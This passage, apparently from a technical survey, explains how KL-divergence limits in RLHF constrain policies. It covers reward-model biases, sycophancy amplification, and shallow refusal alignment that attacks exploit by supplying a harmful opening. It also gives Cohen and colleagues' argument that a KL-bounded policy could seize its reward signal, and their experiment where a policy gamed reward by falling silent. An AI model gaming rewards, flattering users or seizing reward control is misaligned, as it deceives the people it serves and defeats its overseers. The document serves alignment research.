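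A second method, from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), did better. It removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. Lamparth and colleagues used each of five reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, with and without this change. Judges preferred the corrected choices 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four of the models, but only 46.2% of the time for the fifth, after adjusting for length. Choosing from 64 responses uses about 3.2 nats with either version of the reward, so the comparison shows a small gain from using the same divergence differently.

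### Which styles do reward models favour?

Reward models favour other surface features besides length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to be longer, more flattering or vaguer, or to have more lists or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested 100 pairs for each feature on four reward models and three language-model judges, and had three people judge each pair by majority vote.

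The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on about 15% of those that tested lists. The language-model judges preferred flattering answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time.

Some of this preference was already in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses had a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time.

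Reward models also give higher scores to a confident tone. Fein and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers, and all five reward models scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%.

Smaller habits of style can earn reward too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a preference for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the known biases of reward models. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies words that a Llama model used much more often after training on human feedback, and finds that people preferred texts containing more of them.

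Bharadwaj et al. and Fein et al. studied only the scoring models, so their results show which features training could exploit, but not how far a policy would shift or how much KL the shift would use.

### How far do policies shift?

The covariance rule for the exponential tilt, described earlier, also predicts how far a style will spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to features that a response either has or lacks. For small λ, the feature's frequency p changes by about

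λ × p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it)

Suppose a feature adds 1 to the reward and nothing else affects the reward. At λ = 0.5, a feature that appears in half of the reference model's responses rises to 62%, which uses 0.03 nats of the KL budget. A feature in 1% of responses rises only to 1.6%. Features that are already common in the reference model's responses, but not universal, are therefore the easiest to amplify.

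Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the rewards of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. As n grew, best-of-n made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others. They did not report KL, but the divergence of best-of-n can be approximated from n, so the test shows agreement rising with divergence on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward.

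Formatting can shift in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes DPO runs on a Llama 3 model that already used bold text and lists often. Training on preferences from biased reward models made both more common. Bold text in particular increased when examples favouring it were added to a reward model's data.

Restricting one feature can push training towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a KL penalty of 0.02, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They plotted KL during training but based their conclusions on the features in this table.

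| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% |

TriviaQA asks factual questions with free-form answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed at about 61%, so the stronger penalty had not damaged the model's knowledge overall. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty made the policy overconfident by discouraging hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. They did not directly test whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the penalty may also have harmed accuracy in some other way.

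*BA-DPO* (2026) found a similar substitution with the length penalty that Rafailov and colleagues had tested. At its published strength, the penalty shortened answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with markdown formatting from 62% under ordinary DPO to 70%.

A KL penalty can also fail to discourage a habit that the reference policy already has. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* traces its models' overuse of words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward signal that favoured them. OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality associated with the habit in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples of them. If a model fine-tuned on such data serves as the reference, the policy can keep using these words without adding any divergence.

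### When is a longer or tidier answer better?

Comparing answers of equal length can't settle whether extra length is useful. A longer answer may contain more information, and matching by length removes that benefit along with any padding. The 98% figure for WebGPT is therefore an estimate of how much of the reward gain came from length, and it doesn't mean that 98% of the improvement was false.

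Rewriting an answer while keeping its content fixed is a better test of style. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people usually agreed with the reward models about lists but much less about jargon and vagueness, so a policy that uses more lists may be giving readers something they want. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert compares open models before and after preference training and finds that the later answers keep the same facts but replace unbroken prose with definitions, headings and numbered lists. Lambert considers this a real improvement because it makes the answers easier to use.

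Training can also improve answers without making them longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO and with a version that rescales the reward according to length. On a set of difficult chat prompts, ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The length-aware version raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Its gains matched or exceeded those of ordinary GRPO, so most of the length that ordinary GRPO added was unnecessary for a high score.

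Length can distort evaluations as well as training. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that adjusting the AlpacaEval benchmark for length raised its agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Human voters reward style too. In April 2025, Meta announced that a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had placed second on Chatbot Arena. Lambert describes this version as giving long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

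Favouring short answers can also cause problems. Fein and colleagues gave reward models correct answers to mathematics problems in a concise form of about 170 words and a wordy form of about 480. An older reward model favoured the wordy form, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct one when the correct one was wordy. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to leave out useful explanation, and this would use little of the divergence budget, since halving the mean length in the toy model takes only 0.19 nats.

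## Which tokens carry the divergence?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can leave a model's next-token predictions almost unchanged at 83% to 98% of positions. The best-known measurements of safety training show the largest changes in the first few tokens of a response. Changing a few tokens can have a large effect because each token affects everything written after it.

### How one token can redirect a response

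The chain rule splits a response's KL divergence into a sum over its tokens. A token adds nothing if both models assign the same probabilities to the next token given the preceding text, even if the reference model would rarely have written that text.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful. The reference opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and then almost always complies. The other 10% of the time it opens with "Sorry" and then refuses. Training raises the probability of "Sorry" to 99% and changes nothing else. The divergence at the first token is

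0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) = 2.27 − 0.05 ≈ 2.22 nats

Raising the refusal rate from 10% to 99% takes 2.22 nats of divergence, all of it at one token, even if the refusal is 300 tokens long. Spread evenly over the response, the same divergence would be 0.007 nats per token, which would be hard to notice at any single position.

The best policy under a KL limit also concentrates its changes. Applied one token at a time, the exponential tilt is

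π_λ(y_t | x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) × V(y_≤t) / V(y_<t)

Here V is the average of exp(λ × reward) over all the ways the reference might finish the response from that point. A token becomes more probable if choosing it raises V. Where the choice of token doesn't affect V, the ratio is 1 and the tilt matches the reference exactly. So if a reward depends on a few decisions, we should expect the divergence to occur at those decisions.

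### Where training changes a mathematical solution

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it with verifiable rewards. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets token probabilities rise further in each update than standard clipping does. The other was trained with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. The paper compared the trained and base models' next-token distributions at every position in the trained models' answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

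The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so its result shows that most of a policy's predictions can stay nearly unchanged without one.

These figures are for Jensen–Shannon divergence, not KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two models' KL divergences from the average of their distributions. It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the statistics.

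Meng and colleagues also truncated each distribution to the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, because the models sampled from these truncated distributions. This can hide real changes. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the trained model gives it 0.99, both truncated distributions contain only that token, so the measured divergence is zero, even though the KL divergence between the full distributions is at least 0.24 nats. But when they repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions, the vast majority of positions still showed almost no divergence.

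Small changes can also add up, since a thousand positions at 0.005 nats each come to 5 nats. The percentages measure how common large changes are, but not what share of the total KL those changes account for.

On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing an approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses were much less regular, with large divergences scattered throughout.

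The divergence at the same word could vary widely from one place to another. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with DAPO under a stricter limit on each update, fewer token positions changed noticeably, but those that did had higher divergence. The stricter run capped the probability ratio at 1.2, and the other run capped it at 1.28.

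Even at high-divergence positions, the trained models' top choices were mostly tokens that were already likely under the base model. The top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's top choices at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Shifting probability toward tokens that are already likely uses relatively little divergence.

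When Meng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the changes were more widespread. Divergence was higher throughout the response, although it still peaked near the start. This comparison varies the source of the training text as well as the algorithm, and Chen and colleagues' experiments with freshly drawn responses suggest that the source matters a great deal.

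### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions explain the gain in accuracy by generating solutions with both models, a method they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model generates the solution, except that the trained model picks the next token wherever the divergence between the two models exceeds a threshold. In the reverse version, the models swap roles.

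The table shows how many tokens per response had to change before accuracy roughly matched the other model's. It leaves out swaps in which both models picked the same token.

| Problems | Trained model | Direction | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
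| | DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| | DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| | DAPO | Forward | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| | DAPO | Reverse | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

The base model could therefore write more than 90% of a solution and still match the trained model's accuracy. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the gain did not depend on a single token. On AIME 2025, the mixture of base model and SimpleRL outscored SimpleRL by less than one problem in 30, which may be chance.

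In the reverse experiment, the first few swaps noticeably lowered the trained model's accuracy. This result is more surprising because most of the base model's substitutes were sensible, and many would have looked interchangeable with the original tokens to a human reader.

The 38 tokens understate how much mathematics the model learned in training. The procedure runs both models at every position to decide when to swap, so the base model relies on the trained model for where to intervene as well as for the tokens themselves.

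The team also tried to use the pattern to improve training by giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities were already changing a lot between updates. This raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving more weight to the tokens that were changing least raised it to 44.9%. So the experiment gives little reason to focus training on the high-divergence tokens.

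### The opening of a refusal

Safety training can produce refusals by changing even fewer tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this with base models that had received no safety training. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B gave a harmful response 68.6% of the time. The rate fell to 14.4% when the researchers made its response start with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the longer opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

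The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal follows this kind of apology. A developer could therefore make a model look mostly safe by only making such openings more likely.

To check whether real safety training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained versions of both models with their base versions, token by token. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They concluded that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" (a term from Gao and colleagues) on those first few tokens, and called the result shallow safety alignment.

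The measurement doesn't quite support the claim about the budget. The divergence was measured along harmful answers that another model had written. The safety-trained Llama model would almost never have produced these answers itself, since it opened 96.1% of its responses to the same requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it gives the supplied answers almost no weight. The profile does show that once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. This serious weakness helps explain why several kinds of attack work by getting the model past its usual opening.

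Qi and colleagues also measured divergence on a policy's own responses for the opposite process. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing, then compared it with the version before fine-tuning. The divergence was again largest at the first few tokens.

They then tested whether these tokens were responsible by penalising changes to the first five much more heavily than changes to later ones. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful responses 88.9% of the time without the extra penalty and 4.6% of the time with it. When the fine-tuning data were harmless, the penalty reduced performance only a little. Scores on a database-query task fell from 99.1% to 98.5%, although accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell further, from 41.7% to 37.4%. In effect, the method replaces the single β of a KL penalty with a different β at each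 position.

More recent models show a similar early peak. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had been given a safety instruction. Along the uninstructed model's own responses to 500 harmful requests, the difference between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer. These responses came from the model before safety training, so this profile doesn't show where a fine-tuned model uses its allowed KL divergence either.

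### Why safety training stays near the start

The best policy under a tight KL limit changes later tokens as well as the first few, so the limit is not a good explanation for shallow alignment. In the earlier model that opens with "Sure" or "Sorry", suppose the reference refuses after "Sure" once in a thousand times. If a refusal gets a reward of 1 and compliance gets 0, the exponential tilt with λ = 10 opens with "Sorry" 99% of the time and, when it does open with "Sure", still refuses 96% of the time. The divergence after "Sure" is 6.4 nats, but the policy says "Sure" in fewer than 1% of responses, so this adds only 0.06 nats to the total.

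Training can miss this policy because the missing part adds so little reward. In reinforcement learning, as Qi and colleagues point out, a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening, so it rarely loses reward for what it would write next. Supervised data has the same gap, because people who write example refusals have no reason to begin them with half of a harmful answer.

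*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains the early concentration through the gradients. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue a response in the way it began. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives high probability to the tokens that continue it. If the model gives the next training token probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) has size 1 − p. This is 0.9 when p = 0.1 but 0.01 when p = 0.99, so training on the later tokens of a refusal barely changes the model.

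Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the base model's confidence at later positions is close to 1 and the training steps are small enough, its predictions there change little. But the models they measured were less confident than the proof assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the gradient is half its maximum size, which would weaken learning at later positions but not stop it.

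The explanation may hold even without such high confidence. If the refusals in the training data continue the way the base model's own refusals would, the updates from different examples cancel on average, because the expected gradient of log π is zero when the text is sampled from π.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives a related result for reinforcement learning that does not depend on confidence. The training gradient at a position equals the covariance between the gradient of the token's log probability and the expected harm of the whole response once that token is known. Once a response's harmfulness is settled, later tokens can't change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and their positions receive no training signal. The tilt's formula has the same property, since V no longer changes once the reward is settled.

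*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had earlier also attributed the pattern to gradients that concentrate at early positions and a training signal that weakens over the course of the response. If any of these accounts is right, safety training should reach further into the response when later tokens affect the loss or the reward.

### Training that reaches further

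Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the safety-trained Llama model on 256 examples of recovery. In half of the training draws, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The training substantially increased the model's divergence from the base model at the later tokens of supplied harmful answers. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the model went on to give harmful content 42% to 57% of the time before this training, depending on how much they supplied, and 3% to 5% of the time afterward. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

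Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained to recover from a bad start was still fairly easy to divert partway through a refusal. Training it to recover at random points in the response worked much better. They argue that models should be able to recover from harmful text wherever it appears, and that depth alone is an incomplete measure of safety.

The strongest evidence that safety training can change a whole response comes from models that reason at length before they answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (*SAVeR²*, 2026) trained such models with separate rewards for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content throughout, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and being useful. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data.

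This fits the gradient explanations, because a long chain of reasoning can lose reward at almost any point. But the comparison with earlier work is inexact. Sun and colleagues average the divergence over responses in a dataset without specifying which model wrote them, so the profile may not describe the policy's own responses. Their method also includes a short supervised stage, which could account for part of the spread.

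Reasoning models do not always show this pattern. In another experiment on reasoning models, a safety instruction had its main effect near the start of the response. Fu and colleagues trained each model to match its safety-instructed copy on responses the model had just written. This reduced the early gap between the two, while supervised training on the model's own stored safe responses left a gap along the whole response. Matching the copy also gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, with the largest gain, 8.85 points, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Concentrating the changes near the start helped here because it left the rest of the model's behaviour alone.

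In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the same concentration. Their model first assesses what the user wants, then writes "comply" or "refuse", and only then replies. In one version, the reward depends only on that decision and whether a reply follows. In their token-level analysis, training mostly affected the short deliberation before the reply. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training raised the average share of safe responses across five tests of multi-turn attacks from 66.3% to 90.4%. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused on one test from 8.0% to 20.4%.

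The decision controlled the reply even before training. When the researchers forced the model to write "refuse", the reply was always safe. Training therefore mostly had to improve the model's decisions about when to refuse.

### Is a sparse change a superficial one?

A sparse change can still matter a great deal, as DAPO's gain in accuracy shows. Sparsity is better evidence of where the ability came from than of how much the change matters. The base model could write most of a successful solution, and the trained model usually chose tokens that the base model already ranked among the most likely, so training seems to have drawn largely on steps the base model could already take. Meng and colleagues caution that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still be important, and these were more common in their stronger model.

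"Superficial" can also mean easy to undo, and the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how easily training can be undone. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, safety-trained models refused reliably when they wrote the openings of their own responses, but often failed to refuse when given a harmful opening to continue. The mathematics models also lost accuracy after a few token substitutions, although the researchers chose the positions where substitutions were most likely to reduce it.

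The KL divergence from the reference also doesn't show whether a policy recovers from a bad opening. In the example with "Sure" and "Sorry", the total divergence differs by only 0.06 nats between a policy that recovers and one that doesn't. To tell them apart, a developer has to start the model on responses it would not have generated and see how it continues.

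## How far can behaviour change within a small budget?

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can do something in every response that its reference does only once in about 22,000 responses. The same budget can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion behaviour to about one half. The budget completely rules out only behaviour that has zero probability under the reference. The reference is usually trained to imitate people, and it may give small probabilities to things those people would never do.

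### The most that K nats allow

Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether it contains a threat. Suppose the property has probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained one. As with length and style, the KL divergence splits into the part due to the property's frequency and a remainder that can't be negative. Therefore

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

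The two sides are equal if the policy changes only how often the property occurs and keeps everything else in its original proportions. The largest probability reachable within K nats is therefore the q at which the right side equals K. At q = 1 the right side is −log p, so making an event certain takes 10 nats if its original probability was 1 in 22,026.

The table shows the largest probability an event can reach under three budgets.

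| Probability under the reference | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 39% | 74% |

Even very rare events can become common within a small KL budget. Under a 10-nat limit, fine-tuning can raise an event's probability from one in a trillion to 39%. The limit guarantees that an event stays below 1% only if its probability under the reference model is below about 10^−437.

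The reason is that KL divergence is an average of log ratios. In the one-in-a-billion case, the log ratio is about 20 for responses with the property and −0.7 for the rest. Each group makes up roughly half the responses, so the average is about 10.

These ceilings don't hold for single prompts if the limit applies only to the average over prompts, since a policy could use 1,000 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the others.

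A policy reaches these ceilings only if it uses its whole KL budget to make one event more likely, which the best policy would do if the reward for that event were high enough. Best-of-n can't get close to them because it makes a response at most n times as likely. With n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion behaviour to at most about 1 in 17,000.

A KL limit rules out any behaviour that has zero probability under the reference model, but this rarely helps with a language model. The model's final layer gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response is possible unless the developer blocks some tokens.

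### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Ideally, developers would measure divergence from a policy they trust, such as the behaviour of careful people. Nobody can compute the probability of each thing those people might do, so developers use a model that has learned to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitution can undo the protection a KL limit seems to offer.

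KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy and the people can both be close to the imitator while the policy is infinitely far from the people. In the paper's example, the people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, the divergence of the people from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. A policy with a budget of 4.6 nats could take the action every time.

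Training on human text does not close this gap, because the training loss averages over what people wrote. The loss rises steeply if the model gives a low probability to something people write, but hardly rises if the model gives 1% to something they never write.

### A theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues then work out how much probability an ideal imitator would assign to reward-seeking behaviour. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can run exactly. It gives every computable model of how people might act a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes the model. It then updates the weights using the actions people took.

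The theorem concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any program that predicts human actions, and add a condition to it. Once E has happened, the program instead predicts the actions of a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The addition takes Δ extra bits, which describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus a fixed amount of code. The modified program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
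3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.
4. Every program in the mixture has a modified version like this. When E first happens, the modified versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

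The log ratio between the reward-seeking policy and the imitator can then never exceed Δ × ln 2, which gives

KL(π ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ × ln 2 nats

The paper's statement of the theorem divides by log 2, but its proof leads to this form.

The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, however long that is. If Δ were 1,000 bits, a policy could pursue near-maximal reward for a million actions with a total KL divergence of 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per action. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved.

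More training data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the next new one takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, some distant dates always have short descriptions, and the first arrival of such a date counts as a new event. An agent can wait for one without using any of its budget by copying the imitator until then.

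Whether such a policy is dangerous depends on further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can get close to the maximum reward only through unsafe behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and that is capable enough to find that behaviour. The theorem proves only that a suitable policy exists, and training might not find it.

The theorem also does not show that 10 nats would be enough. Ten nats correspond to about 14 bits of code, and no useful program is that short. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ as small, but it has to include a search procedure and Bayes' rule, which would probably take hundreds of bits at least. The theorem is therefore more relevant to budgets of hundreds of nats, far above the targets in early RLHF.

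The largest gap is between Solomonoff induction and a real language model. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded. Their argument is a reason to test real models, but we can't use it to predict how much probability a given model will assign to bad behaviour.

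They also show that a limit on total variation distance would be worse than one on KL. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.1 would allow a policy to do something 10% of the time that a perfectly trustworthy reference never does.

### An experiment with a hard cap

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy for the teacher. After each reply, a sentiment classifier scored from 0 to 1 how positive the student sounded, and this score was the policy's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

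The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but struggled to tune it. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the policy didn't learn.

The team built the limit into the network instead. For each token, the network outputs a proposed distribution and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program mixes the proposal with Mixtral's distribution in the ratio that gives the required divergence, then deducts the log ratio of the chosen token from the budget. The team trained with PPO for 6 million steps and raised the budget from zero to 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

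With both budgets, the policies learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and it uses so few tokens that a silent conversation has room for many more replies. For illustration, if an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and earned the maximum reward of 1, a conversation would earn about 6. If an empty exchange took 8 tokens, a conversation of empty exchanges would earn 16.

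With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher fell silent early and so did the student. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the policy to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies. It still used almost all of that budget to move the conversation towards silence, with moderate success.

Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. The student's replies probably made the pattern more stable, because the team generated them at a temperature of 0.05, at which Mixtral nearly always picked its most likely token.

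The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens, kept the same total budgets and trained for another 3 million steps. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the budget per token had halved, which might have been expected to make the teacher behave more like Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

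GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations from different policies. The table shows how often it chose the policy with the larger budget, counting Mixtral's budget as zero. The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points either way.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
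| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The team trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it had learned to get much less reward than the others. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a budget permits, but the 10-nat results then describe only the runs in which optimisation worked. They may overstate how much damage a typical run would do under that cap.

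Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policies had moved further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is talking. If they are right, a policy that always did this would be more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral.

This is a guess about human text, and the pattern may be more common than they suppose, because text on the web includes blank forms and templates where speaker labels follow one another with nothing in between. The argument is also weaker for a policy that falls silent only some of the time. If a policy fell silent in half of its conversations, then by the two-outcome formula it would be more than 10 nats from the people only if they fell silent in fewer than about one in two billion conversations.

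In the experiment, reward training moved a capable base model towards simple, poor behaviour under a strict KL limit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves one part of the theory untested. The theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe because it maximises a simple reward, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple for unrelated reasons. The evidence also comes from one task and one base model, which is now several generations old.

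### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with an imitator that deliberately underestimates probabilities, a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator, the person it copies, from most to least probable. It keeps every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives. In one worked example, the remaining models' probabilities for an action ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

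If the models the imitator keeps include the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the demonstrator, so a policy within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of the demonstrator. Such a policy gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do. If α is a hundredth of the true model's prior weight, there is at least a 99% chance that the imitator always keeps the true model.

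This removes the difference between the imitator and the people, but it doesn't change how far behaviour can move within K nats. If the people do something harmful once in 22,000 times, 10 nats are still enough for the fine-tuned model to do it every time.

The imitator also needs someone to answer its questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking is cubed at each step and summed over all steps, the expected total is finite. Questions therefore become rare but need not stop. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions on average in its first million steps.

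In the paper's toy example, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. About three in eight steps involved a client request, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of requests. No client left in any run.

Real demonstrators are much harder to model. The guarantee requires the true model to be among the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Choosing α also requires an estimate of that model's prior weight. Nobody knows how to approximate the method at the scale of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference policy. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one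 without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models.

### Replies and later work

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the paper's plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. A person can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria, even if the cure involves steps no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and describe their goal as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Another commenter pointed out that rewards are also hard to extend to new situations, so limits based on imitation may be no worse in this respect.

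The same discussion compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. One suggestion was to check whether a summary of the response looks normal, as well as checking token by token. A summary of the silent conversations would immediately look odd, even though most of their tokens add almost nothing to the KL divergence.

Other researchers have studied asking for help without a KL limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, try to minimise the chance of an irreparable mistake while asking a mentor only a limited number of questions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that any algorithm with their guarantee against catastrophe also earns high reward in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement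 learning.

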